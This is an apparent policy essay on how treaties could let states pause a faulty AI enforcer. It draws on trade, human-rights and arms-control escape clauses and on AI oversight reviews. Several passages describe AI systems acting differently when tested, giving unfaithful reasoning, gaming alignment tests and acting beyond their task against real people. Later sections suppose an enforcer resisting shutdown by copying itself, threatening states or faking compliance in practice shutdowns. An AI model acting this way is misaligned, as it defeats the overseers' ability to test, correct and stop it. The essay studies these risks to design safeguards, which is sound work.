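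These methods protect the original design, including any flaws in it. If each of five copies independently makes a mistake one time in ten, the majority will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. But if all five have inherited the same flaw, they will make the same mistake, and resetting them will restore the flaw. Keeping copies in many places would also make the system harder to switch off, because a pause would have to reach all of them.

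Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such stability is feasible, but they allow that almost nobody may want to create a highly stable institution whose goal they could never change. Their definition also permits an override, because an institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. States could therefore build an enforcer that resisted hackers, accidents and its own drift but still obeyed a properly authorised order to stop.

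### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a less centralised design. Each state would use AI agents that follow its instructions unless that would breach a particular treaty. The agents might manage supplies, plan military operations or analyse intelligence. They would prevent breaches by refusing to take part, and no shared system would need the power to punish a state.

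Suppose an official tells an agent to order engines for 50 missiles. The agent would look for treaty provisions that the order might breach and work through the plausible readings of each. If the text was unclear, it might consult other rules of international law or a tribunal's past decisions. It would then estimate how likely the order was to breach the treaty. If the risk was higher than the treaty allowed, the agent would refuse and might suggest a lawful alternative.

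If an agent wrongly refused the order, the state would lose engines it was entitled to buy and would want to override the agent at once. If the agent wrongly placed the order, the harm would fall on the state's rivals, and the state would have little reason to report the mistake. States would therefore use a right to release agents from the treaty mostly to correct mistakes that hurt them. A state that wanted more missiles could also use the right by falsely claiming that its agent had made a mistake.

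*Treaty-Following AI* discusses several ways an agent might go wrong. The agent might favour readings that please its government, or follow the treaty only when it recognises that it is being tested. Its written reasoning might not reflect how it reached its decision. Outsiders could also try to skew the agent's reading of the treaty by planting false records of how states apply it. The article suggests testing agents until all parties accept their judgments, having lawyers review them, and restricting them to authenticated records. It does not say what should happen to an agent while someone investigates a suspected fault.

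The article covers disputes over what a treaty means in more detail. It predicts that governments will want agents that consider their own state's interests when several readings are defensible, so two countries' agents might apply the same cap differently. A tribunal could settle these disputes after an incident, or rule on hypothetical cases in advance, and the agents would follow its decisions. These rulings would help with an honest misreading, but not with an agent that had stopped following the treaty. The article also warns that states might withdraw if the tribunal strayed too far from their intentions, and cites the dispute over the WTO's Appellate Body as an example of the risks of poor design.

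*Treaty-Following AI* leaves open when a state should be able to withdraw, derogate or make reservations exempting it from particular terms. Its main point here is that terms can vary between states without confusing the agents, provided each agent knows which terms apply to its own government. It lists suspension clauses only among the possible consequences of a breach. Suspension for breach, as under the Vienna Convention, would not cover a technical fault for which no state was to blame.

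The article states that governments will, or should, still be able to pause their agents at a moment's notice, and it treats this control as a reason to hold them legally responsible for what the agents do. But pausing an agent would not by itself stop the missile order, because an official could place it instead, or the state could start another agent without the treaty constraint.

Other states would need a way to detect such a switch. The article suggests checking that an agent's weights still match an approved version, or making agents connect regularly to a certified server that audits their legal judgments. Checking the weights would also flag a good-faith repair, because a retrained model would no longer match the approved version. The parties would need a quick way to approve repairs, or a state might have to choose between running a faulty agent and appearing to cheat.

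### What an override would do in each design

Forethought's essay also describes how a state could use AI to bind itself. A country could hand control of its weapons to an AI system that would retaliate against a breach even if its leaders later lost their nerve. It could also install a system that would damage the country's own assets if its government broke the deal.

| Design | What the AI does | Effect of an override | Who loses protection |
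|---|---|---|---|
| Shared enforcer | Detects breaches and punishes any party | Halts enforcement for everyone | All the parties |
| Treaty-following agents | Refuse instructions that would breach the treaty | Frees one state's agents from the treaty | The other parties |
| Automatic retaliation | Punishes a rival's breach | Removes one state's threat | Mainly the state that overrides it |
| Automatic self-punishment | Harms its own state if that state breaks the deal | Removes one state's penalty | The other parties |

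A state is least likely to abuse an override that mainly weakens its own defences, so rivals could probably let each government cancel its own automatic retaliation. They would have much more reason to worry if a government could cancel a punishment imposed on it or release its agents from a treaty.

### Withdrawal and revision in a draft AI treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a complete draft treaty with commentary. They want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task until it can be done safely. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. A technical body would oversee inspections, and the United States and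 China would be the first members of the treaty's governing council.

The treaty would last indefinitely. Its withdrawal clause uses the "extraordinary events" wording from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but requires 12 months' notice instead of three. In that time, the departing state would have to remove its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment from its territory, or permanently disable them. Even after it left, other states could sabotage or bomb its AI facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

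These terms make sense if a single defector could endanger everyone. But they would do little for a state that complained the technical body had become unreliable or biased. That state would remain under the body's supervision for another year, lose its AI hardware, and still face attack based on evidence that the same body might have helped produce.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to stop states from leaving, citing North Korea as an example. They present their own terms as minimal and list stronger deterrents that negotiators could add.

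The complaints procedure is fast, but it is designed for complaints about another state's conduct. A government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council can then investigate, order more monitoring or call for sanctions. The complaint also goes to the council and the director-general, but neither has a deadline for responding if the fault lies in the inspection system.

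Small repairs would be fairly easy because the technical body could change definitions and inspection methods itself, unless the council vetoed the change. That would work if the body recognised its own mistake. Changing the structure of the agreement would require the council to adopt an amendment by consensus. Members outside the council could only recommend amendments, although all of them could attend a review conference every three years. At the start, the United States and China could therefore change the treaty together over everyone else's objections, and either could block a change that all the other members wanted.

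A different version of the treaty appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its Article XIV would let any member propose an amendment, which the parties would formally consider if a third of them agreed. All members would normally have to accept the amendment, but if the council recommended it, it would pass unless a member rejected it within 90 days. This veto gives small states much more say, but it also lets any one of them block a fix to the treaty's structure.

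### When limits on AI should end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how states should decide to relax a limit on computing power for training AI. Finke reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None specified a goal that would end the treaty once achieved. Their exit terms mainly set rules for a state that wanted to leave before the treaty had served its purpose.

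Finke compares possible conditions for raising the limit. In order of importance, a good condition should track the danger, leave states some control, be easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties. A fixed date is easy to verify but does not show whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research tracks the danger better, but states may disagree about how much is enough. An absence of accidents would be weak evidence of safety, and anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one deliberately.

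Finke recommends setting a fixed term and using it to work out better conditions. A new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties had not agreed on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

| Matter | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
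| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 4 months |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Extraordinary events that threaten the state's supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| What a departing state gives up | Large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | Not specified |
| Who can relax the limits | The technical body, unless the council vetoes the change | The parties, on conditions that a new organisation proposes |

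The notice periods differ because the two proposals address different dangers. Scher and colleagues want time to ensure that a departing state cannot build superintelligence. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement might catch up while its members hold back. Builders have completed a leading AI data centre in as little as four months, so a member that gave four months' notice could be free of the limit by the time an outsider finished a new facility. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

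The parties to an AI-enforced treaty could borrow Finke's idea of settling the conditions later. They might begin with a few obvious grounds for a pause, such as a failed sensor, and let an independent body add others as the system's typical failures became clear. The drawback is that the list would be shortest in the early years, when the enforcer was least tested.

Under Finke's expiry rule, if every party must accept the conditions or the extension, one government that wants the agreement to end can refuse both and let the limits lapse. Finke suggests that a chosen group of parties could decide instead.

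### Whether to make binding deals early

Forethought's essay considers whether states should make lasting agreements before they know how advanced AI will turn out. Its argument for doing so is that uncertainty makes some bargains possible. Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an equal chance of winning a decisive advantage. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If each government values every doubling of its resources equally, it would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, the square root of 10,000 × 1. A deal could guarantee each government 5,000.

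An even split would appeal to both countries as long as neither had more than about a 92 percent chance of winning. Above that, the likely winner would rather gamble. Waiting for more information could therefore prevent a deal, because it might show that one country's chance is above that level.

The essay's main argument against early deals is that people would make enormous, hard-to-reverse decisions before they understood them. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and most sold them almost immediately for trivial sums. Governments might make similar mistakes, especially if their leaders did not understand or trust AI advice. The methods for enforcing an early deal would also be relatively untested.

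As a safeguard, the parties could limit the deal's duration by dividing only the resources they expected to use in the next 20 years and negotiating again near the end of that period. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty similarly provided for a review after 30 years. But a country that had grown stronger would demand better terms, and both countries might race to strengthen their positions as the deadline approached.

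A temporary pause could preserve more of the original bargain, because the states could stop a failed enforcer, repair it and restart it without reopening the division of resources. A country that had grown stronger might still refuse to restart the enforcer without better terms, so the treaty would have to make resumption the default.

The essay also suggests, mainly for private contracts, that parties could let a future AI model void a deal if the model judged that they had made it unwisely. For states, this would mean trusting one AI system to correct a decision about another, and it would end the agreement instead of pausing it.

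*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* tentatively favours early deals with safeguards. It regards power-sharing between major countries as the most promising kind, though also the hardest to achieve. Early agreement seems reasonable for the division of resources, where delay can destroy the bargain. The case for committing early to a particular AI enforcer is much weaker, since states could agree on the division now and keep the right to replace the enforcer later.

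### Off-switches and other near equivalents

Several proposals include ways to stop AI hardware. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's clusters. Another option is a licence that chips need to keep running. If a country left the treaty, the others could stop renewing its licences.

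Of these, licensing is closer to a suspension clause, because states could restore a licence later. States could license an AI enforcer by making its chips stop working unless enough members renewed their approval every month. A system that nobody trusted would then shut down without anyone having to attack it. But a government that expected to be caught cheating could also withhold its approval in any month.

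A multi-sovereign system would spread this power more widely. An international organisation would hold most of the world's advanced computing power in a few secure sites and could cut off dangerous projects. Member states could also monitor the work and halt it, first through collective off-switches and, in extreme cases, by acting alone. This would let them restrain the organisation if it abused its position.

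This is the only design discussed here that gives states a direct check on a central authority, but it is meant for halting dangerous AI development and does not cover how to police a separate agreement during a halt. How well it works also depends on how many states must act together to trigger a halt. Suppose each of ten members could stop the system alone, and each had a 5 percent chance of misusing that power in a given year. If their decisions were independent, the chance of at least one unjustified halt would be about 40 percent each year. Requiring all ten to agree would nearly eliminate that risk, but would let any member block a halt.

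The draft treaty's rules on force are closer to a full suspension clause than any of its rules on leaving. A state that attacks another's AI project must publish a statement as soon as security permits, explaining the attack's purpose, identifying its targets and setting the conditions for stopping. It must stop once those conditions are met, and the council reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. States could adapt these requirements for pausing a shared AI enforcer, but they would have to add monitoring during the pause and a way to restart the system, because the draft's rules are meant for shutting down a project permanently.

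## Which features limited abuse, and where an AI enforcer differs

Nobody has tried any of these AI proposals, so the evidence on how states would use a right to pause has to come from existing treaty clauses. The table compares those clauses with one withdrawal clause and with three pauses that no treaty provided for: the blocking of the WTO's appeals court, Russia's suspension of New START and Ukraine's suspension of the mine ban.

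| Clause or pause | Trigger | Who decides | What stays in force | Price | Return rule | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade safeguards since 1995 | Serious injury from a surge of imports | A national authority, then WTO panels | All other trade duties | Compensation or retaliation, often barred for three years | Four years, or eight with an extension | About seven a year, far fewer than antidumping duties |
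| GATT security exception | War or another international emergency | The state, though panels check that the emergency exists | All other trade duties | None | None | Mostly wars and acute crises for decades, more use recently |
| Blocking of the WTO appeals court | None | Any one member | All trade duties, and panel hearings | None | All members must agree to appointments | No working appeals court since December 2019 |
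| Human-rights derogations | Emergency threatening the life of the nation | The government, with later review | The non-derogable core | Public notice and scrutiny | When the government says the emergency is over | Notices in about a fifth of emergencies |
| Gold standard | Major war | The government | The promise to restore the old gold price | Dearer credit for a state that stayed off gold | Old price, some time after the war | Core countries returned before 1914, many others did not |
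| Bretton Woods | "Fundamental disequilibrium" | The member, with IMF objections to larger changes | The peg, at a new rate | Loss of IMF money after a valid objection | None | Large economies delayed too long |
| European Exchange Rate Mechanism | A rate the government could not hold | The members together | The peg, at a new rate | None set | None | Eleven realignments by 1987, then hardly any until the 1992 crisis |
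| EU national fiscal clause | Exceptional events outside the country's control | The Commission and the Council | Deficit and debt limits | None set | End of 2028 | Wide use, return not yet tested |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty withdrawal | "Extraordinary events" | The departing state | Nothing after exit | None set | None | North Korea claimed to have left, then tested a bomb |
| New START suspension | None in the treaty | Russia | Weapons limits, by promise | Matching American steps | "General de-escalation" | Limits roughly kept, inspections never resumed |
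| Mine ban suspension | None in the treaty | Ukraine | Nothing in the ban | Objections from other members | End of the military threat | No return so far |

### What went with restraint

Restraint is better measured by whether governments that used a clause had a genuine emergency and resumed their obligations when it was over. How often they used it is a poor measure. Safeguards were rare mostly because governments found antidumping duties more convenient, and Britain put off devaluing in the 1960s until the delay did real damage.

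The gold standard did well on this test in its core countries, and any outsider could check its trigger. But Argentina and Chile left gold without a major war, so a clear trigger makes misuse easy to see without preventing it. A clear trigger also does little to limit what a government does in a real emergency, as Altan's imprisonment in Turkey showed.

Independent reviewers had their clearest successes with the American steel tariffs in 2003 and Britain's detention of foreign suspects in 2004. In both cases somebody was ready to act on the ruling, as the EU had prepared its retaliation and the British Parliament replaced the detention scheme. But the United States kept its metal tariffs after losing again in 2022, and the Greek junta left the Council of Europe when reviewers found against it. The core gold-standard countries kept their promises without any international reviewer.

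Governments clearly respond to what they must give up to use an escape clause, or they would not have preferred antidumping duties. How strongly they respond is less certain. They used Article XIX more as compensation became less common, as one would expect if having to compensate deterred them, but still only a few times a year. Helfer suggests that the chance of a WTO challenge also deterred false claims. Russia did not resume New START inspections even after the United States withheld the same cooperation.

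A fixed end date forces a government to act if it wants to extend a suspension. In 1875 the United States set a date for returning to gold, and it met that date. Britain missed two such dates after 1815 but later returned. Peru's 60-day limit on emergencies mostly led to more notices. The EU's steel safeguard expired on time, but other restrictions replaced it.

Domestic audiences helped limit abuse when they had something at stake, as lenders did under the gold standard and American steel users did in 2003. They helped much less when a measure affected foreigners or when voters and judges had little power. Helfer concludes that derogation clauses "appear to matter least where they are needed most".

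In the cases that went well, a lender, a trading partner or a domestic court could usually penalize the government if it didn't resume its treaty obligations. The clause's wording seems to have helped mainly by giving them a date or a definition to hold the government to.

### How far to trust the pattern

The table's eleven rows are too few to separate the effects of five features, which can each be present or absent and so combine in 32 ways. The rows also aren't independent. The same few governments appear repeatedly, and features tend to be introduced together. For example, the WTO introduced deadlines, stricter investigations and stronger review of safeguards at the same time.

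Governments also choose which terms to write. Helfer cites research by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, who found that treaties facing an enforcement problem are more likely to have long notice periods. Long notice could therefore appear to go with bad behaviour merely because drafters used it where they expected trouble. Selection can also make a strict term look more effective than it is. Rich, stable countries were able to follow the gold standard's strict rule, but they might have kept almost any promise about their currencies.

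The features are still worth copying because there is a plausible reason each would work. But the record doesn't show how much any one of them would restrain a government, and it is even weaker evidence about a clause for pausing an AI enforcer.

### One state's pause stops enforcement for everyone

Helfer points out that a flexibility tool one state can use alone normally reduces risk only for that state, while joint decisions generally reduce it for all the parties. But if one state paused a shared AI enforcer, the risks would change for every member, for better or worse depending on whether the enforcer was faulty.

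That affects what the state should pay. In *Economic "Necessity" in International Law*, Sykes compares two kinds of emergency in American law. A boat owner who ties up at a stranger's dock in a storm must pay for any damage to the dock, because he is saving his own boat. But officials who destroy a house to stop a fire from reaching a town are not personally liable, even if the wind later changes and the house would have survived. They are protecting other people, and the prospect of paying might stop them from acting.

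A state that pauses an AI enforcer could be in either position, and at first nobody may know which. Charging the state for every false alarm would discourage useful pauses. It would be fairer to charge only for unreasonable ones, but someone would have to reconstruct what the state knew at the time. Sykes warns that gathering such information afterwards can be costly or even impossible.

This is a reason to design the clause differently rather than omit it. The more members a pause affects, the stronger the argument for deciding jointly and for pausing only the function that has failed. An enforcer that mistook clouds for missile silos could stop acting on satellite images but continue to act on factory sensor data. A partial pause would not help if the fault lay in the system's aims, because its aims would affect everything it did.

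### Establishing a fault when the system keeps the records

A WTO panel can compare import figures from several governments, but inspectors of an AI enforcer might have to rely on logs that the suspect system wrote. Outside reviews of today's AI companies offer the nearest evidence on what inspectors could establish, because those companies also hold most of the information under review.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains why the company thought its Claude models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It argues that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as they get larger.

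Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk from misalignment was low in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

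Limits to an AI enforcer's capability would offer little reassurance, because the enforcer would have to be capable enough to catch governments hiding weapons, and states would have given it the power to punish them.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Anthropic has since started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the aim is to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators.

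More access does not always settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret that evidence, much of which had several plausible explanations. States would probably be at least as protective of their military secrets.

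People who agree about the danger can also disagree about whether a trigger has occurred. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. That threshold concerned AI's ability to automate research, not misalignment, but a treaty's trigger could cause the same kind of dispute.

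Independent evidence can help. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that catastrophe from a model automating research was very unlikely. METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the company's evidence. It also noticed that Anthropic's summary of an internal survey had counted one missing answer as a negative one, a kind of mistake an outsider can catch only by seeing the underlying data.

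For misalignment, such evidence has no agreed measure to feed into, because there is no settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the tests. Oversight may also be getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than expected.

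All this evidence comes from general-purpose models that private companies developed and partly kept secret. Rival states building a joint enforcer could make it narrower, freeze its software between inspections and give every state its own copy of the logs. They would also have stronger reasons to deceive one another and the system. The reviews therefore can't show how often an enforcer would be misaligned or how well purpose-built inspections would work. But they show that in 2026 skilled reviewers could not confidently rule out misalignment, even with a developer's cooperation.

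Misalignment is hard to establish, which weakens the case for any suspension clause that uses it as the trigger. States could pause the enforcer at any time if they only needed to show that nobody could rule out misalignment, but they might never be able to pause it if they first had to prove misalignment. The best solution is to use the system's conduct as the trigger, since people can often agree on what a system did before they agree on why.

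The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did something like this. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in a cyber test had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designed the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had made the changes by the start of October and could resume most of the work. None of these conditions required a finding about the agents' aims. But the institute was pausing its own work and did not have to persuade a rival to let it resume.

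People who agree on what happened may still disagree about the cause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Nathan Calvin's criticism of a letter that Anthropic sent to Congress after Claude had hacked outsiders. The letter attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. A state that was benefiting from a faulty enforcer would have an incentive to call the fault a misconfiguration, so the right to pause the enforcer should not depend on which explanation is correct.

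### Faults that a state causes itself

A boat owner who can always shelter at someone else's dock may sail in weather he should have avoided. Economists call this moral hazard. Sykes describes two legal remedies. The law can make the owner pay for any damage he causes, even if he was careful, or it can deny shelter to owners whose carelessness put them in danger. The customary plea of necessity and Pelc's test for trade emergencies resemble the second.

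If a state sabotaged an AI enforcer, denying a pause would be a mistake, because the system would still be broken and might be fining innocent members. A 1908 Vermont case suggests a better approach. The court held a dock owner liable because his servant had cast a boat adrift in a storm. Sykes suspects that the court would have disapproved of this even if the boat's owner had been foolish to go out, since the people on board might have drowned. By the same reasoning, the members should stop a sabotaged enforcer first and deal with the saboteur afterwards.

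The saboteur would still get the pause it wanted, so the agreement would have to take away its gains. Sykes argues that compensation is most useful when the amount is easy to calculate and hard to get wrong. That might be true of a deposit the enforcer failed to collect, but not of the harm from a rival's extra missiles. The risk of sabotage is a reason for stricter terms, but it does not weaken the case for a clause, because sabotage is one more way an enforcer could fail.

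### Harm that comes faster than notice

Withdrawal clauses and the Vienna Convention's default rules usually require long notice, whereas a provisional safeguard or a derogation can take effect before any outside review. Because an AI enforcer acts quickly, its speed is a reason to include an escape clause rather than rely on withdrawal or the default rules.

Even a fast procedure might be too slow. An enforcer that wrongly seized one deposit an hour would seize 2,160 during a 90-day notice period, and 36 in the time that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty gives a government just to acknowledge a complaint.

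Slowing down the enforcer may be easier than speeding up the governments. If each seizure took effect ten days after the enforcer announced it, members could stop many mistakes before anyone lost money. The delay would hardly weaken deterrence, because the deposit would already be in escrow, where the offender could not move it. But an enforcer that had to stop an attack in progress could not wait ten days, and a mistake there might be over before any government had read the notice. A suspension clause therefore offers very little protection against the first error in using such powers.

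### Gains that outlast the pause

A state could use a brief pause to gain an advantage it would never give back. But leaving a faulty enforcer running could also do permanent damage, so whoever decides on a pause has to compare the two risks.

Suppose a two-week pause gives some state a 10 percent chance of secretly gaining an advantage that would do 100 units of harm to the others. The expected harm from the pause is 10 units. If a faulty enforcer would do 50 units of permanent harm in the same two weeks, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 20 percent. Fallback enforcement that reduced the chance of successful cheating to 2 percent would lower that threshold to 4 percent.

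For weapons that take months to build, the danger of a lapse is mainly a reason to have good fallback enforcement. That danger weakens the case for an escape clause much more when a state could do something irreversible in hours, such as copying a banned AI model, because the fallback might not detect it in time.

Some duties could also outlast the arrangement that created them. Helfer mentions investment treaties that keep protecting existing investments for 10, 15 or 20 years after the treaty ends. A similar rule could make missiles built during a pause count against the cap afterwards.

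### A system that does not stop

The clauses in the table apply to governments, and even the WTO's appeals court could not keep running without new judges. A misaligned AI enforcer, however, might be able to resist suspension whatever the treaty says, by copying itself to other computers or threatening to penalise any state that tried to shut it down.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It is less confident about containing such a model, saying only that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. An enforcer would probably be harder to contain than a company's model, because its designers would have built it to keep working when a state attacked it.

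This difference weakens the case for a clause more than any other. A written right to pause could be dangerous if it persuaded governments to hand over power they would otherwise have kept. The best reply is that states could keep physical control of the system's electricity, network connections and money. The clause would then establish when they may use that control, so that a state cutting the power under agreed conditions would not look like an attacker.

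Practice shutdowns would give some reassurance, but a system that recognised them as practice might comply and still resist a real shutdown. If states could not be reasonably sure of stopping the enforcer by force, they would be safer not giving it the power to punish them.

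## A suspension clause for an AI enforcer, worked through

Suppose ten states cap their missile production and each places a deposit in escrow. An AI enforcer monitors their factories and bases, and announces every seizure of a deposit ten days before it takes effect. The states control its electricity, network connections and money, so they can stop it. They still need to agree on when to stop it and how to start it again.

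The clause described here is an illustration that combines parts of existing treaties. No government or author has proposed it, and its deadlines and majorities are assumptions.

### The parts of the clause

The best model for an immediate pause is the "challenge inspection" in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the treaty's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and preparations begin at once. The Executive Council, a committee of members, can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes. A pause could likewise take effect at once and stand unless a large majority quickly voted to reverse it.

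| Part | What the clause provides | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The enforcer fails a scheduled test, or a member presents evidence that it broke its published rules | The UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests because of what its agents had done |
| Immediate pause | The suspect function stops at once, unless three-quarters of the uninvolved members vote within 12 hours to restart it | Challenge inspections and provisional trade safeguards |
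| Review | Permanent inspectors, with their own computers and copies of the records, report within 14 days | The international inspectors of the chemical weapons ban |
| What continues | The missile cap, the sensors, the records and a ban on interfering with other members' satellites | Non-derogable human rights, and satellite clauses in two-party arms treaties |
| Fallback enforcement | Human inspectors look for breaches, and a human panel decides on penalties | Inspectors who lived beside missile factories from the late 1980s |
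| Price | A member that makes an unfounded claim pays for the pause and a fine, but an honest mistake backed by evidence costs nothing | The review of abusive requests for challenge inspections |
| Return | A pause that a member requested ends after 14 days unless the inspectors put the chance of a fault above an agreed threshold. A pause that follows a failed test lasts until they put it below the threshold | Time limits on safeguards, and the return of United Nations sanctions on Iran |

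A failed test starts a pause even if no member requests one. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms treaties. It reports that governments have tended not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron, and it recommends automatic triggers for a future treaty on AI. Members of the missile agreement might likewise hesitate to complain about an enforcer whose mistakes benefited a powerful ally.

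The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a good precedent for the fallback inspectors. For thirteen years, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. If ten states all inspected one another, they would need 90 such arrangements, so a joint inspectorate would be more practical. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors about ten times as often as two-party treaties did.

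Finding missiles and finding faults in an AI system require different experts. Inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers working on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The members would have to pay close to what those engineers earn, and keep the team employed even in years when nothing went wrong. Hiring the team early might also make governments more willing to accept a stricter enforcer, because they would know that somebody could already check it. Beshkar and Bond cite a study by Kucik and Reinhardt, who similarly found that countries with antidumping laws already in place were more likely to join the WTO and accepted lower tariff caps.

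Members would accept the human panel's authority by signing the treaty, so none could decline it the way governments can decline to join the WTO's substitute appeals court.

### How likely a fault has to be

Inspectors will rarely be certain that the enforcer is faulty, so the members need to decide how likely a fault must be to justify a pause. Let H be the total harm if a faulty enforcer keeps running, and L the total harm from suspending a sound one, mainly through weaker deterrence. If the chance of a fault is p, letting the enforcer run has an expected cost of p × H, and suspending it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. Suspension is cheaper when:

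p > L / (H + L)

If H is 1,000 and L is 50, the threshold is 50/1,050, or about 4.8 percent. The formula assumes that suspending a faulty enforcer does no harm, because the enforcer was not protecting anyone. If the suspension did 50 units of harm in that case too, the threshold would be L/H, or 5 percent.

Suppose the enforcer has a 2 percent chance of developing a serious fault in any year, and the inspectors test it once a year. The test catches 90 percent of faults but also raises a false alarm in 5 percent of fault-free years. These rates are invented, since there is no enforcer to measure. Over 1,000 years, the enforcer would develop 20 faults on average, and the test would catch 18 of them. It would also raise 49 false alarms in the other 980 years. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27 percent, would be real.

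The members should still suspend the enforcer after every alarm. The 49 needless pauses would cost them 2,450 in total, but ignoring the 18 real faults would cost 18,000.

If suspending a sound enforcer did more harm, it would be worth waiting for a second test with different sensors and software, because two independent alarms would raise the chance of a fault to 87 percent.

| Harm from suspending a sound enforcer (L) | Threshold | Suspend after one alarm (27 percent)? | Suspend after two alarms (87 percent)? |
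|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.8 percent | Yes | Yes |
| 200 | 16.7 percent | Yes | Yes |
| 500 | 33.3 percent | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 50 percent | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 90.9 percent | No | No |

A single alarm is no longer enough to justify suspension once L exceeds about 367. L might be well below that for an enforcer that only collected fines. It might be far higher for one that protected its members from a surprise attack, and the members would then have to keep the enforcer running despite serious doubts.

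More frequent testing also lowers the chance that any one alarm indicates a real fault. If the inspectors ran the same test every month, a single alarm would imply only about a 3 percent chance of a fault, because a new fault is much less likely to appear in a month than in a year. Even with L at 50, that would be too low to justify a pause. The inspectors would need a more accurate test, or would have to repeat the test before stopping anything.

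A complaint from a government that is about to lose its deposit is even weaker evidence. Suppose such a government would report a fault in 90 percent of the cases where one existed and in half of those where none did. After its complaint, the chance of a fault would be only 3.5 percent, again below the threshold. The clause therefore requires evidence as well as a complaint.

### Why a low threshold needs inspectors and a price

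The 4.8 percent threshold assumes that L is only 50, which holds only if cheating remains risky during a pause. If there were too few fallback inspectors, or they took weeks to arrive, L might be 500, and one failed test would no longer justify stopping the enforcer. Members that cut back on human inspectors therefore also lose some of their ability to correct the enforcer.

The strength of the inspectors' fallback enforcement also affects how large the fine for a false claim must be. Suppose a government that has cheated stands to lose a deposit of 30. The clause postpones this penalty but doesn't cancel it, so a false claim helps only if the government can use the pause to hide the evidence. With strong fallback enforcement, it might have a 10 percent chance of doing so, for an expected gain of 3. A fine slightly above 3 would deter it, provided the inspectors could tell afterwards that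 the claim was false. With weak fallback enforcement, the chance might be 50 percent, and the fine would have to exceed 15.

The fine must be low enough that honest governments still request a pause when they have good evidence of a fault. Suppose a government's evidence is as strong as a failed test, which makes the chance of a fault 27 percent, and the ten members share any harm equally. The government can expect to save itself about 23 units by requesting a pause. But if it had to pay a fine whenever there turned out to be no fault, which would happen 73 percent of the time, any fine above about 32 units would deter it from making the request. The members together would then miss an expected gain of about 232 units.

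A government that believed the enforcer was faulty but could not accept the consequences of saying so might disconnect its sensors or leave the agreement, as states do in Rosendorff and Milner's model when the penalty for using an escape clause is too high.

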